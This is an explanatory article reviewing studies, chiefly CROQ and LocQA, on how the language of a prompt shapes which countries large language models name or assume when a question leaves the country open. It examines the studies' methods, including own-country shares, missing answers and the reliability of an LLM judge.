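# Does the language of a prompt determine which countries a large language model names?

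## How a prompt can leave the country open

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receive questions in dozens of languages, and many of those questions have answers that vary by country. For example, the answer to "What is the national emergency phone number?" is 999 in Britain, 911 in the United States and 112 in Spain, but nothing in the question shows which country the user has in mind. Often the only information available to the model is the wording of the question and the language it is written in.

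Models mostly answer questions that depend on the country even when the prompt doesn't name one. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on LocQA, a set of 44 such questions asked in 12 languages. Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, one model replied "911", which is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gave the date of the American one, 17 September 1787. A model asked in Korean for the user's international dialling code listed +82 for Korea, +1 for the United States and Canada, and +81 for Japan.

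When questions are about customs, the countries a model names can change almost completely with the language of the prompt. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 Culture-Related Open Questions (CROQ), such as "What values shape family life?", and put them to eight models in 24 languages. They told each model to be brief and to choose the place itself. The models referred to Germany 277 times when the questions were in English and 6,927 times when the same questions were in German.

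The prompt language is the language in which the user writes. An open-country question does not name a country, though its answer depends on one. An own country is a country where the prompt language is official, and the own-country share is the percentage of prompts in a language that lead to a reference to an own country (66% on average in CROQ). A model's default country is the one whose facts or rules it supplies when the user names none. Official status is a rough criterion. It makes India an own country of English as well as of Hindi, and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues concede that it may not match where people use a language.

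### How a model arrives at a country

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next piece, given all the text so far. The software draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. No step establishes where the user is, and one early draw can determine which country the answer is about. If the first words drawn happen to be "In Mexico", all later probabilities depend on a text that contains "Mexico", and the rest of the answer will normally be about Mexico.

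A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into that draw. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives Mexico a probability of 0.5, Spain 0.3 and Japan 0.2. At a temperature of 1, Mexico comes up in half the answers. At 0.1 it comes up in more than 99% of them, so a near-unanimous count of answers may come from a fairly modest lead in the underlying probabilities. Wang and Suresh (2026) used 0.1 in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, a study of legal and administrative questions in English and Chinese. They also set top-p to 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of likely pieces whose probabilities reach 0.9. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues left the settings at each provider's defaults.

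The probabilities come from training. The first stage produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict the text in a very large collection. Languages have very unequal shares of such collections. English makes up about 45% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A language with a lot of text available for training is called high-resource, and one with little is called low-resource. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. Hausa has some 94 million speakers and Basque has fewer than a million, but Hausa's share of Common Crawl is less than a tenth of Basque's.

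A base model continues text, so it may follow a bare question with more questions instead of an answer. To get usable answers from base models, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues had to put solved examples before each question. These included "Who wrote '1984'?" and two examples in which the answer begins by choosing a country. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. They start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example prompts paired with good answers, and usually then use other methods that reward preferred answers. Any of these stages could change which country the model names.

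Tens of thousands of free-form answers are too many to check for countries by hand, so most of these studies use a second language model, called a judge, to label the answers of the first. In CROQ the judge lists up to five countries or regions that an answer mentions or clearly implies. Normalized entropy then measures how evenly the references are spread, from 0 if every reference goes to one country to 1 if all countries get equal numbers. For two countries that split the references 90 to 10, it is about 0.47.

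### Why a language is weak evidence of a country

The language of a prompt gives some information about which country it concerns. Someone who writes in Japanese or Hebrew is probably asking about Japan or Israel. Mor-Lan and colleagues looked for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language, and settled on one country each for Japanese, Hebrew, Hindi and Italian, seven each for English and French, and 20 for Spanish. By their count, though, French is an official language of 29 countries, from France and Switzerland to Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so a question in French about the tax year could concern any of them.

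The user's country can matter to a medical question even when the language is the same. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a patient in Argentina or a health worker in rural Mexico. Clinical norms and available resources differ greatly among the three. According to the paper, language still stands in for culture because it is always present, whereas users rarely mention their health system or local guidelines.

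One country can also have several languages. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) uses Luxembourg as an example, which has three official languages (Luxembourgish, French and German), writes its laws in French, and has many workers who commute daily from France, Belgium and Germany. A question in German about notice periods might come from someone who lives in Trier, Germany, and has a contract under Luxembourg law. Neither the language nor the user's home address would show which country's rules apply.

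Wang and Suresh point out that immigrants, international students and members of diasporas often write in the language they find most comfortable, which may not be the language of the country whose rules apply to them. Second-language speakers also make it harder to infer a country from the language of a prompt, especially in English, which people write all over the world. One of Wang and Suresh's prompts is "unemployment insurance and its coverage", which names no country. If a model responds with American rules, it misleads a user in Germany, who may not notice because the answer reads so fluently.

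Mor-Lan and colleagues count it as a failure when a model gives an American answer to a question in French, because the model has disregarded the only clue it had about the country. Wang and Suresh see a risk in a model supplying Chinese rules because the question was in Chinese. Both concerns seem justified, since language is a good clue for some purposes and a bad one for others. A question in Indonesian is strong evidence that the user doesn't mean the United States, but a question in Spanish is hardly any evidence that the user means Peru rather than Chile.

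Localization means fitting an answer to the place the user is asking about or from. A model can fail at this even when it has the right fact. For example, it may give 112 as the emergency number when the prompt names Spain, but 911 when a user in Seville asks in Spanish without naming the country. Researchers call the difference in success between these two situations the explicit-implicit localization gap. Tests that name the country in every prompt can't detect this gap.

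### Four things that prompt language might change

Studies of prompt language measure at least four outcomes, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

The simplest measure is which country the model names. A researcher asks a question that mentions no country, such as "What values shape family life?", and counts the countries named in the replies, for example Japan or Mexico.

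The country whose facts the model assumes is harder to identify, since an answer such as "911" may not name a country. The researcher has to infer the country from the fact, and sometimes several fit. LocQA's answer key gives 21 as the legal drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian could be drawing on either. Mor-Lan and colleagues correct for such coincidences when they measure how far models lean toward the United States. Assumptions can also be less specific than a single fact. According to *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), models use different cultural information when the same query is asked in different languages.

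A third outcome is the national origin of the people and things an answer mentions, such as a singer, a dish or an inventor. MAKIEval, a test in 13 languages that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues review, identifies them by linking the cultural items in an answer to Wikidata, a public database. Asked who invented the radio, a model can switch between Marconi, an Italian, and Popov, a Russian, without mentioning either country. *Same question, different history* (2026) examines whether the query language changes which nation's claimant gets the credit in disputes like this one.

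Finally, prompt language might change the attitude a model expresses toward a country. In these cases the user has usually named the country, so the model doesn't choose one. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that models seldom changed their position when the experimenters switched from English to French, Russian or simplified Chinese. But *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that prompt language accounts for five times as much of the systematic variation in political stance as the choice of model. Both results could be correct, because a stance on a political topic differs from an opinion of a country. Neither gives much reason to expect that a model will talk about France when prompted in French.

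### Early tests

The preference for countries where the prompt's language is spoken is older than chatbots. In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) studied mBERT, a model trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages to fill in blanks rather than hold conversations. They gave it many sentences of the form "X was created in ___", each with a different X, and had it rank the possible countries. Its most frequent choice was Germany in German (217 times), Italy in Italian (167), the Netherlands in Dutch (172) and Japan in English (170). When the blank called for something other than a country, the answers often varied much less between languages. For example, the most common answer for a product's developer was Microsoft in all four languages.

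*DLAMA* (2023) later cautioned that such a result is not bias if most of the test facts for a language really do point to that country. This is a fair objection to any single count, and it might well explain the Japan result in English. It explains the switch from Germany to Italy less well, because Kassner and colleagues used the same facts in each language for this comparison.

A year after the mBERT study, *GEOMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reported a result that looks like the reverse. It tested 11 models on everyday knowledge about the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, with 3,125 prompts in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. A typical prompt reads "In traditional Kenyan weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually", and the model fills the blank from a list of colours. The country whose facts the most models got right most often was India for prompts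 in English, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, and the United States for prompts in Persian. One would have expected Kenya for Swahili and Iran for Persian.

Hindi was therefore the only language whose best-probed country was the one where people mainly speak it, and the margin was narrow. India came first for five of the 11 models in Hindi, including one tie with Kenya. Yin and colleagues suggest that people seldom write down what everyone around them knows, so a country's ordinary facts may turn up more often in foreign text. Their evidence is thin. "Rice", "staple food" and "China" occur together 25 times in the English Wikipedia and three times in the Chinese one, but the English one is 7.6 times as large, so the two rates are nearly equal.

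GeoMLAMA tested what models knew about a country that the prompt named, so the models had no country to choose. Yin and colleagues also scored each candidate answer with and without the country in the sentence and subtracted the second score from the first, which removes whatever the model would have filled in by default. In a separate test they deleted the country, and most models then matched Indian facts most often. But such a match doesn't identify a country, because red, for example, is the usual wedding colour in both India and China. The models were all pretrained models from about 2019 to 2021, used without fine-tuning.

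Both studies tested mBERT. When the prompt left the country blank, the model favoured Germany in German and Italy in Italian. When the prompt named the country, in the five languages of GeoMLAMA, the model never scored highest on the country that the researchers had paired with the language, such as the United States for English or Kenya for Swahili. The two studies used mostly different languages, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a model can favour a country when filling in the blank even if it answers questions about that country relatively poorly.

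## How often models name a country where the prompt's language is official

In CROQ, models named a country where the prompt's language is official 66% of the time on average, but this share varied considerably by language and model. It was 31% for prompts in English and 83% for prompts in Assamese, and it ranged from 43% to 78% across models. When models named another country, it was most often Japan or the United States.

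### The questions and the judge

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues merged the topics of earlier cultural tests and added more, which gave 66 subtopics in 11 groups, from religion and etiquette to trade and video games. They used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to draft 20 questions per subtopic, then removed repetitions and accidental mentions of a place by hand. Typical questions are "What is the role of neighbors?", "What rivers influence settlements?" and "What commodity markets exist?"

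They then machine-translated the English questions into 23 other languages and edited the results. Thirteen of the 24 languages come from BLEnD, an earlier test of everyday knowledge, and include low-resource languages such as Amharic, Assamese, Hausa and Sundanese. Eight more are among the world's most widely spoken. The last three are Basque, Galician and Catalan, which are official alongside Spanish in parts of Spain. Each model answered 31,680 prompts, so the eight models gave 253,440 answers, or 10,560 per language.

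Every prompt ended with the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." This rules out most replies that only note that customs vary, describe several countries, or request clarification about which country the user meant. CROQ therefore shows which country a model names when it has to choose one, which may differ from what it would mention without the instruction.

GPT-4o-mini, one of the eight models under test, was also the judge that extracted countries from the answers. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tried three instructions for it. One allowed only countries that the answer mentioned explicitly, one allowed reasonable guesses, and the third, which they adopted, put explicit mentions first and left little room for guessing. They checked 264 judgements by hand, one per subtopic in each of English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and 98% were correct. Accuracy was 95% when the judge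 also had to give the region within a country, and 86% on that task in Basque. They did not check the other 20 languages, which include most of the low-resource ones.

### Differences between models

The table lists the eight models by own-country share. The counts for Japan exclude prompts in Japanese, and the counts for the United States exclude prompts in English, because each is an own country for prompts in that language.

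| Model (developer) | Own-country share | Answers with no country | References to Japan | References to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 78% | 4% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small (Mistral) | 73% | 8% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | 71% | 5% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 69% | 3% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 3% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
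| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 65% | 7% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 64% | 6% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command-R (Cohere) | 43% | 15% | 936 | 2,064 |

Seven of the eight models fall between 64% and 78%, a fairly narrow range given that seven companies trained them. Command-R is lower, partly because it often failed to name any country, but leaving those answers out raises its share only to 51%. It also named the widest range of places, averaging 120 different countries or regions per language, compared with 79 for Qwen3-Next.

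A developer's home country seems to matter little. When prompts were not in Chinese, the model from the Chinese company Alibaba referred to China 434 times, fewer than the American models Claude (560) and Llama (524). When prompts were not in French, Magistral, from the French company Mistral, referred to France more than any other model (632 times), but Llama was close behind with 587.

### Differences between languages

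English had the lowest own-country share, even though it is official in an unusually large number of countries. English prompts produced 2,028 references to the United States, 695 to India and 323 to Britain. The next table gives the figures for ten of the 24 languages. Its last column is the average number of different countries or regions that each of the eight models named.

| Prompt language | Share of Common Crawl | Own-country share | Answers with no country | Countries named |
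|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.8% | 31% | 2% | 157 |
| Russian | 6.1% | 36% | 2% | 146 |
| Chinese | 5.2% | 48% | 2% | 142 |
| Hausa | 0.003% | 51% | 31% | 49 |
| French | 4.5% | 56% | 1% | 149 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 66% | 1% | 136 |
| German | 6.0% | 70% | 1% | 122 |
| Hindi | 0.19% | 70% | 16% | 56 |
| Indonesian | 0.95% | 76% | 8% | 78 |
| Assamese | 0.003% | 83% | 1% | 41 |

Hausa looks out of place among the high-resource languages near the top. The judge found no country in almost a third of the Hausa answers. Among the rest, the own-country share was about 74%, much closer to the shares for the other low-resource languages.

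When a language is official in several countries, the own-country share doesn't show which of them a model named. Germany accounted for 94% of the own-country references in German, Brazil for 80% in Portuguese and France for 78% in French. In Spanish, the largest figure that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues report is 41%, for Mexico. Arabic and German prompts produced nearly the same own-country share (69% and 70%), but Egypt received only 22% of the own-country references in Arabic, with the rest spread across many other Arab countries. Normalized entropy, which rises as references spread more evenly, was 0.71 for Arabic and 0.38 for German. A German-speaking user in Germany who asks an open-country question will therefore usually get an answer about Germany, while an Arabic-speaking user in Morocco will usually get one about an Arab country, but probably not Morocco.

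### Japan and the United States

In CROQ, models named Japan more often than any other foreign country, whereas earlier work on cultural bias mostly found that models lean toward the West, particularly the United States. Excluding prompts in each country's own official languages, Japan received 13,261 references and the United States 9,518. India, China and France came next, well behind.

The preference is most striking in English, the only one of the 24 languages in which the most-named country was foreign. In English, models referred to Japan 2,893 times, or about 27 times per 100 prompts, and to the United States 2,028 times. Countries where English is official received 3,223 references in total, slightly more than Japan.

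The two totals are not quite comparable. Models named foreign countries most often when prompted in English, and those prompts count toward Japan's total but not the American one. Without the English and Japanese prompts, Japan's lead shrinks to 10,368 references against 8,782 for the United States. Each country led in 11 of the remaining 22 languages.

Japan did best against the United States in languages with a lot of text, leading by 2,064 to 1,460 in Chinese, 1,423 to 657 in Russian and 843 to 588 in Spanish. The United States led in Korean (1,308 to 1,064), in Persian and in most of the low-resource languages, including Swahili (389 to 230) and Bengali (151 to 73). Models rarely named any foreign country in the low-resource languages, so the margins there are based on few answers. Still, the paper's title, which describes all language models as obsessed with Japanese culture, fits English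 and a handful of other large languages much better than Bengali or Hausa.

Five of the eight models named Japan more often than the United States. GPT-4o-mini and Command-R named the United States more often, and Gemini named both equally often. At one point Fernandez de Landa and colleagues count six models for Japan, which seems to include the tie. Qwen3-Next named Japan almost four times as often as the United States, while Command-R named the United States more than twice as often as Japan. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues trace much of the preference to fine-tuning, but they do not establish why fine-tuning would favor Japan in particular.

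The subject of the question also changes the order. With own countries excluded, Japan came first in seven of the 11 groups of topics: beliefs, social life, education, the arts, food, health, and media. The United States led in geography and economy. In politics and history, Japan fell to third or fourth. Some countries were prominent in only one group. Greece stood out in beliefs, perhaps because that group includes mythology, while China stood out in politics and France in history. South Korea, which models barely mentioned on most topics, came third in media and entertainment.

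Most of these associations are familiar from common writing about the countries. Because of them, Japan's overall lead depends partly on the mix of questions. CROQ has more questions about customs, food and the arts than about industry or rivers, and the United States might well have come first on a test with the opposite balance.

### The amount of text in a language

Models named a wider range of countries in languages with more text available for training. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared each language's share of Common Crawl with the average number of countries that models named in it, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.843. This statistic compares only how the languages rank on the two measures. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

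The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was only 0.498. English accounts for most of the gap between the two figures, because it has ten times French's share of Common Crawl but models named only eight more countries in English than in French. There are only about 200 countries to name, so beyond a certain point more text can't add many.

The rank correlation held for each model separately, from 0.63 for Command-R to 0.81 for Qwen3-Next. But the models differed a good deal within a single language. In Hindi, Claude 3.5 Haiku named 18 different countries or regions and DeepSeek-V3.2 named 107. Having little text in a language therefore does not always limit a model to a narrow range of countries.

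Models tend to name a country where the prompt's language is official more often when that language makes up a smaller share of Common Crawl. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two, but their published figures yield a rank correlation of about −0.72. Without Hausa, for which many answers name no country, the correlation strengthens to about −0.86.

German is the clearest exception. It makes up almost as much of Common Crawl as Russian (6.0% against 6.1%), but its own-country share is 70% and Russian's is 36%. The small number of countries that use German does not by itself explain the high share, because Japanese belongs even more clearly to a single country and has only slightly less text, but its own-country share is 59%. Indonesian and Persian also have similar amounts of text but different own-country shares, at 76% and 57%.

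The number of countries named doesn't always rise with the amount of text in a language. Models named 113 countries in Galician and 114 in Japanese, although Japanese has nearly 200 times as much text. They named 121 in Catalan and 56 in Hindi, which have about equal shares of Common Crawl. Models may be able to use what they learned from Spanish and Portuguese when answering in Galician and Catalan, which are closely related to them, but CROQ wasn't designed to test this.

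Where a language is spoken may also affect the results, so the amount of training text is not necessarily the cause. Many of the low-resource languages in CROQ, such as Assamese, Sundanese and Basque, belong to one fairly small region, unlike English, French or Spanish. Even a sensible guesser with unlimited training text would name a country where the prompt's language is official more often in Assamese than in English. This objection applies less to the comparison of German with Russian, where the amount of text does not explain the result.

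A separate experiment gives some support to the link with text. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) took multiple-choice questions about everyday life from BLEnD, removed references to countries, and asked them in eight languages. They measured how often a model chose the same option in different languages, with 1 meaning complete agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance. For Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest of their three models, agreement was 0.461 among English, Chinese and Spanish but 0.271 among Indonesian, Persian, Korean, Arabic and Greek. For the largest, Gemma 2 27B, it was 0.625 and 0.565 respectively.

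So answers changed more from one lower-resource language to another, as they would if each language made the model more likely to name its own country. Low agreement could also come from mistakes, which are more likely in languages that a model handles badly. The smaller gap in the larger model would fit either explanation.

### Writing about a successful country

An unrelated study in English also found models naming Asian countries. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 everyday tasks to six models and to 100 people in the United States recruited online. One task was to write a paragraph on a country that had enjoyed "a lot of success in recent years", beginning with the country's name so that the choices were easy to count. Each model did the task 100 times, with no memory of its earlier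 answers.

Between 57% and 100% of each model's paragraphs were about an Asian country. Among the people, 47% chose an Asian country, 21% a North American one and 8% an African one. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that wrote about an African country. All six models differed from the people by more than chance would explain.

These results fit CROQ's finding that English prompts don't automatically lead to the United States. They are weaker evidence of a preference for Japan, because Arunasalam and colleagues report continents, and an Asian success story could just as well be Singapore, South Korea or India. The words "in recent years" also favour countries whose economies have grown quickly. Nearly half of the Americans made the same choice, so the models seem to have given a common human answer more often than people do.

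Another task in the same study had the opposite result. When Arunasalam and colleagues asked for ten famous Olympic swimmers and their countries, the people named Asian swimmers 28% of the time, more often than any model did. The models leaned toward North America, even more so when the prompt didn't ask for the swimmers' countries. This task alone would suggest that models underrepresent Asia.

The United States also comes first in recommendations. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models favoured American entities over European and Asian ones. The models put the United States among their top three travel destinations and wine regions for every group of users in the test. DeepSeek, like Gemini and GPT, strongly preferred American universities, especially to Asian ones. Together with CROQ's results by topic, this suggests that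 the foreign country models favour depends on the subject. They tend to name Japan when asked about customs or food, and the United States when asked about economics or where to study.

### Evidence from newer models

Several of the eight models that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe as frontier models were the small, cheap versions in their developers' ranges, and the version of Command-R dates from August 2024. The models that wrote about successful countries are even older and include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Arunasalam and colleagues collected most of those models' answers in August and September 2024.

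No one appears to have repeated CROQ on the leading models of late 2026. Related work from that year is not a substitute, partly because studies in this field often use small or older models. The three models that Resck and colleagues tested date from 2024. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (October 2026) still reports results for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, alongside Mistral Small and Qwen 3.

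The closest thing to a broader check is *Beyond Surface Cues* (Shrestha, 2026), which analyzed 89,253 texts about 18 occupations, written by 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The texts were rated for how relevant different cultural contexts were to them. In every combination of language and type of text, the culture associated with the language received the highest average rating. This agrees with CROQ in direction, but relevance ratings can't be converted into an own-country share. Part of the signal also came from surface features. After the texts were translated, their original language was much harder to identify, and masking the names made it harder still.

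It is hard to predict what a repeat of CROQ would find. GPT-4o-mini has the highest own-country share of the eight models and Command-R the lowest, though they came out within weeks of each other in 2024. A model's age is evidently a poor guide to its share, so these percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for the models' successors.

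## What the own-country share does and does not measure

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues calculate the own-country share by dividing the number of references to own countries by the number of prompts (10,560 in each language). The judge lists up to five places per answer, so one answer can add several references. An answer in Spanish that compares Mexico with Peru may count twice, which would make the share overstate how many answers are about an own country.

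In Korean, the own-country share depends on the denominator. The published counts show 6,191 references to own countries. Dividing these by all prompts gives 59%, the published share. Leaving out the 1,580 answers in which the judge found no country reduces the denominator to 8,980 prompts and raises the share to 69%. Dividing by all references instead gives at most 54%, because own countries and the twelve foreign countries in the published table together received 11,482. One caption in the paper calls the share a percentage of references, but the figures only fit a division by prompts.

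### Answers that name no country

An answer counted as naming no country lowers the share as much as an answer about a foreign country, but it may mean something different. The model may have refused to answer, described a custom without saying where people follow it, or named a place that the judge failed to recognize. The percentages in this table are calculated from the published counts.

| Prompt language | Answers with no country | Own-country share of all prompts | Own-country share without missing answers |
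|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 1,189 | 78% | 88% |
| Sundanese | 995 | 79% | 87% |
| Hindi | 1,706 | 70% | 84% |
| Assamese | 140 | 83% | 84% |
| Hausa | 3,270 | 51% | 74% |
| German | 71 | 70% | 70% |
| Korean | 1,580 | 59% | 69% |
| English | 192 | 31% | 31% |

Excluding missing answers raises the own-country share over all 24 languages from 66% to 70%. Bengali replaces Assamese at the top, and Assamese drops to sixth. German and Hindi have the same published share, but Hindi is 14 percentage points ahead when missing answers are excluded.

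The share of all prompts better reflects what users get. The share without missing answers is more informative about which countries models name most often when they name any, but using it this way means assuming that the missing answers would have divided like the rest. That is a big assumption for Hausa, whose share would be 82% if all 3,270 missing answers were about an own country and 51% if none were.

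Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also add own-country references and missing answers together. The sum averages 72% of prompts, and they treat a high sum as typical of low-resource languages. It is hard to interpret because it combines answers about the user's likely country with answers about no country.

Missing answers can also distort comparisons between models. In LocQA, the judge found none of the listed answers in 18.2% of responses, and the figure ranged from 5% to 51% across models. Models that gave fewer listed answers automatically scored lower for American bias. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only responses that contained a listed answer. The new ranking of models was similar to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

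### Which countries count as own

CROQ defines a language's own countries as those where it has official status, but the paper doesn't list them, and its tables don't always follow the definition. France counts as an own country for Basque and Catalan, although its only official language is French. Without the references to France, the Basque share would fall from 78% to 72% and the Catalan share from 72% to 69%. Italy doesn't count as an own country for German, although German is official in the Italian province of South Tyrol. Brazil seems to count as one for Galician, because the published average for Brazil is only correct if it excludes Galician.

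The Japanese figures contain a larger discrepancy. Japan is practically the only country where Japanese has official status, so nearly all own-country references should be references to Japan. But the paper reports 6,213 own-country references and 5,584 references to Japan, and it does not explain the other 629. They may be references to regions such as Hokkaido, since the judge's instructions cover states as well as countries. If only references to Japan counted, the Japanese share would be 53% instead of 59%.

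Regions probably matter even more for Assamese, which has the highest published share. Assamese is official in Assam, a state of India, yet only 2,900 of its 8,732 own-country references are to India. Most of the rest are presumably to Assam, so an answer that mentions "Assam, India" might count twice. If every answer that mentioned India also mentioned Assam, the references would come from only 5,832 answers, or 55% of prompts. The published counts do not show how often answers mentioned both, so double counting may have inflated the 83% share for Assamese.

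A different definition would also change the results for larger languages. Mor-Lan and colleagues, who select countries by their number of native speakers, leave India out for English and include the United States for Spanish. Making the same two changes in CROQ would lower the English share from 31% to 24% and raise the Spanish share from 66% to 71%.

Languages that are official in many countries also tend to have a higher own-country share by chance. A program that picked one of the world's roughly 195 countries at random would name a French-speaking one about 15% of the time, using Mor-Lan and colleagues' count of 29, but would name Japan only 0.5% of the time. English is official in more than 50 countries, so its share would be over 25%, not far below the actual 31%. Models don't pick countries at random, however, and most of their own-country references in English are to the United States.

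### Countries that models name in every language

Models name Japan often in nearly every language, so not every reference to Japan in a Japanese answer is due to the prompt language. Let *r* be the number of references to a country per 100 prompts in its own language, and let *b*, the baseline, be the number per 100 prompts in the other 23 languages. The effect of the language can be expressed as a difference, *r* − *b*, or as a ratio, *r* / *b*. The table gives both, calculated from the published counts.

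| Country and language | In that language (*r*) | In the other languages (*b*) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, German | 65.6 | 0.9 | 64.7 | 75 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 58.7 | 0.9 | 57.8 | 68 |
| Japan, Japanese | 52.9 | 5.5 | 47.4 | 9.7 |
| China, Chinese | 45.3 | 1.6 | 43.7 | 28 |
| France, French | 44.1 | 1.7 | 42.4 | 26 |
| Russia, Russian | 36.2 | 0.3 | 35.9 | 117 |
| United States, English | 19.2 | 3.9 | 15.3 | 4.9 |
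| Egypt, Arabic | 15.6 | 0.5 | 15.1 | 30 |

Russian ranks sixth by the difference but first by the ratio, while Japanese drops from third to seventh. The rankings change because the ratio has a lower ceiling for countries that are named often across languages. If every Japanese prompt led to one reference to Japan, the ratio would be only about 18, while the equivalent for Russia would be above 300. Ratios with a very small baseline are also unstable. Russia's baseline comes from 755 references, 119 of them from prompts in Azerbaijani.

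For most purposes the difference seems more useful, since it measures how many answers in a hundred change with the language, but it depends on the baseline. In most of the other 23 languages, models mainly name that language's own countries, which leaves few answers that could name Japan. English has the lowest own-country share, so it may be a better guide to which countries models name when the language has little influence. Compared with English prompts, Japanese prompts add only 25 references to Japan per 100, a ratio of 1.9, while German prompts still add 63 references to Germany. The published shares for Japanese and German (59% and 70%) are much closer together.

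Mor-Lan and colleagues take their baseline from LocQA's answer key instead of from other languages. They calculate how often a model gives the American answer, then subtract how often that answer is also correct locally. In non-English responses, the American answer appeared 59% of the time for questions about law and 41% of the time for questions about the state and country, such as the currency or the voting cycle. The American answer is also the local one for 54% of the law questions and 10% of the state and country questions. After subtraction, law has the smaller excess, at 5 points compared with 30 for state and country.

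For countries that share a language, such as Spain and Mexico, Mor-Lan and colleagues divide a country's share of the matches in the model's answers by its share of the matches in the answer key. A ratio of 1 means that the country is neither overrepresented nor underrepresented in the model's answers. A response with no listed answer adds nothing to the model's matches, so missing answers do not distort this ratio the way they distort the difference.

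### How many countries, and how evenly

CROQ measures the spread of references by counting the countries that a model names and by normalized entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of references that go to country *i*, and *n* is the number of countries named, then

normalized entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*.

Suppose a model makes 100 references, 70 of them to Mexico and 10 each to Spain, Peru and Chile. With logarithms to base 2, Mexico contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.36 to the entropy, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.33, for a total of 1.36. Dividing by log 4 = 2 gives a normalized entropy of 0.68. If the model then names ten more countries once each, the country count rises from 4 to 14, but normalized entropy falls to 0.52 because most of the 14 countries hardly appear. A model can therefore name more countries and still spread its references less evenly among them.

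Neither measure reflects which countries the model names. Normalized entropy is nearly the same in English (0.69) and Arabic (0.71), although the own-country share is 31% in English and 69% in Arabic. The English references are spread mostly over foreign countries, and the Arabic references mostly over Arab ones. High entropy is therefore not evidence that the prompt language has little effect.

### The link with the amount of text

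To calculate the rank correlation of −0.72 between a language's share of Common Crawl and its own-country share, one ranks the 24 languages on each measure and takes the difference *d* between each language's two ranks. English is first for text and last for own-country share, so its *d* is 23 and its *d*² is 529. Greek is 13th on both, so it adds nothing. The squares add up to 3,966, and the standard formula gives

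1 − 6 × 3,966 / (24 × (24² − 1)) = −0.72.

With the missing answers removed from the denominator, the squares add up to 4,160 and the correlation becomes −0.81. The missing answers weaken the link rather than cause it. The link may still partly reflect where people speak each language.

### The instruction to choose a place

Every CROQ prompt tells the model to choose a place, so the own-country share may be well above the share in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented figures, that without this instruction a model would name a country in 40% of its answers, and that 66% of those would name an own country. Then only about 26% of all its answers would name an own country.

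The instruction may also change how a model interprets the question. "What is the role of neighbors? Choose yourself the place" could be a request for an interesting example rather than a guess at where the user lives. Japan would be a reasonable example to give an English speaker but a poor guess at where they live. This may explain some of Japan's lead in English, but we can't test that with CROQ because it has no version without the instruction.

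Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tried a different prompt format on three assistants from OLMo, a family of open models. They used the prompt they had written for base models, which includes solved examples, and gave it in English. The assistants still tended to name the United States and Japan most often. But that prompt also pushes the model to choose a country, so the test shows only that the preference persists when the format changes.

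LocQA is closer to ordinary use because its main test gives the model only the question. Models then often list answers for several countries, which makes it harder to tell which country they prefer. A forced choice avoids this problem and makes results easier to compare across languages.

### How reliable the judge is

The 98% accuracy of CROQ's judge comes from 66 answers in each of four languages. The judge was right on all of them in English and Catalan, and on 64 of 66 in Spanish and in Basque. With only 66 answers per language, a judge with a true error rate of about 4% could still get a perfect score. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also used the same answers to choose between three versions of the judge's instructions, so the winning version's score is probably a little too high. When the judge had to extract regions as well as countries, the two rejected versions scored 71% and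 69% on average, against 95% for the chosen one.

All four languages use the Latin alphabet, while 11 of the other 20 do not. Answers are missing for 1% to 2% of prompts in three of the four, and for 9% in Basque. The rates are higher in Hausa (31%), Hindi (16%), Korean (15%), Bengali and Amharic (11% each), and nobody checked the judge in these languages.

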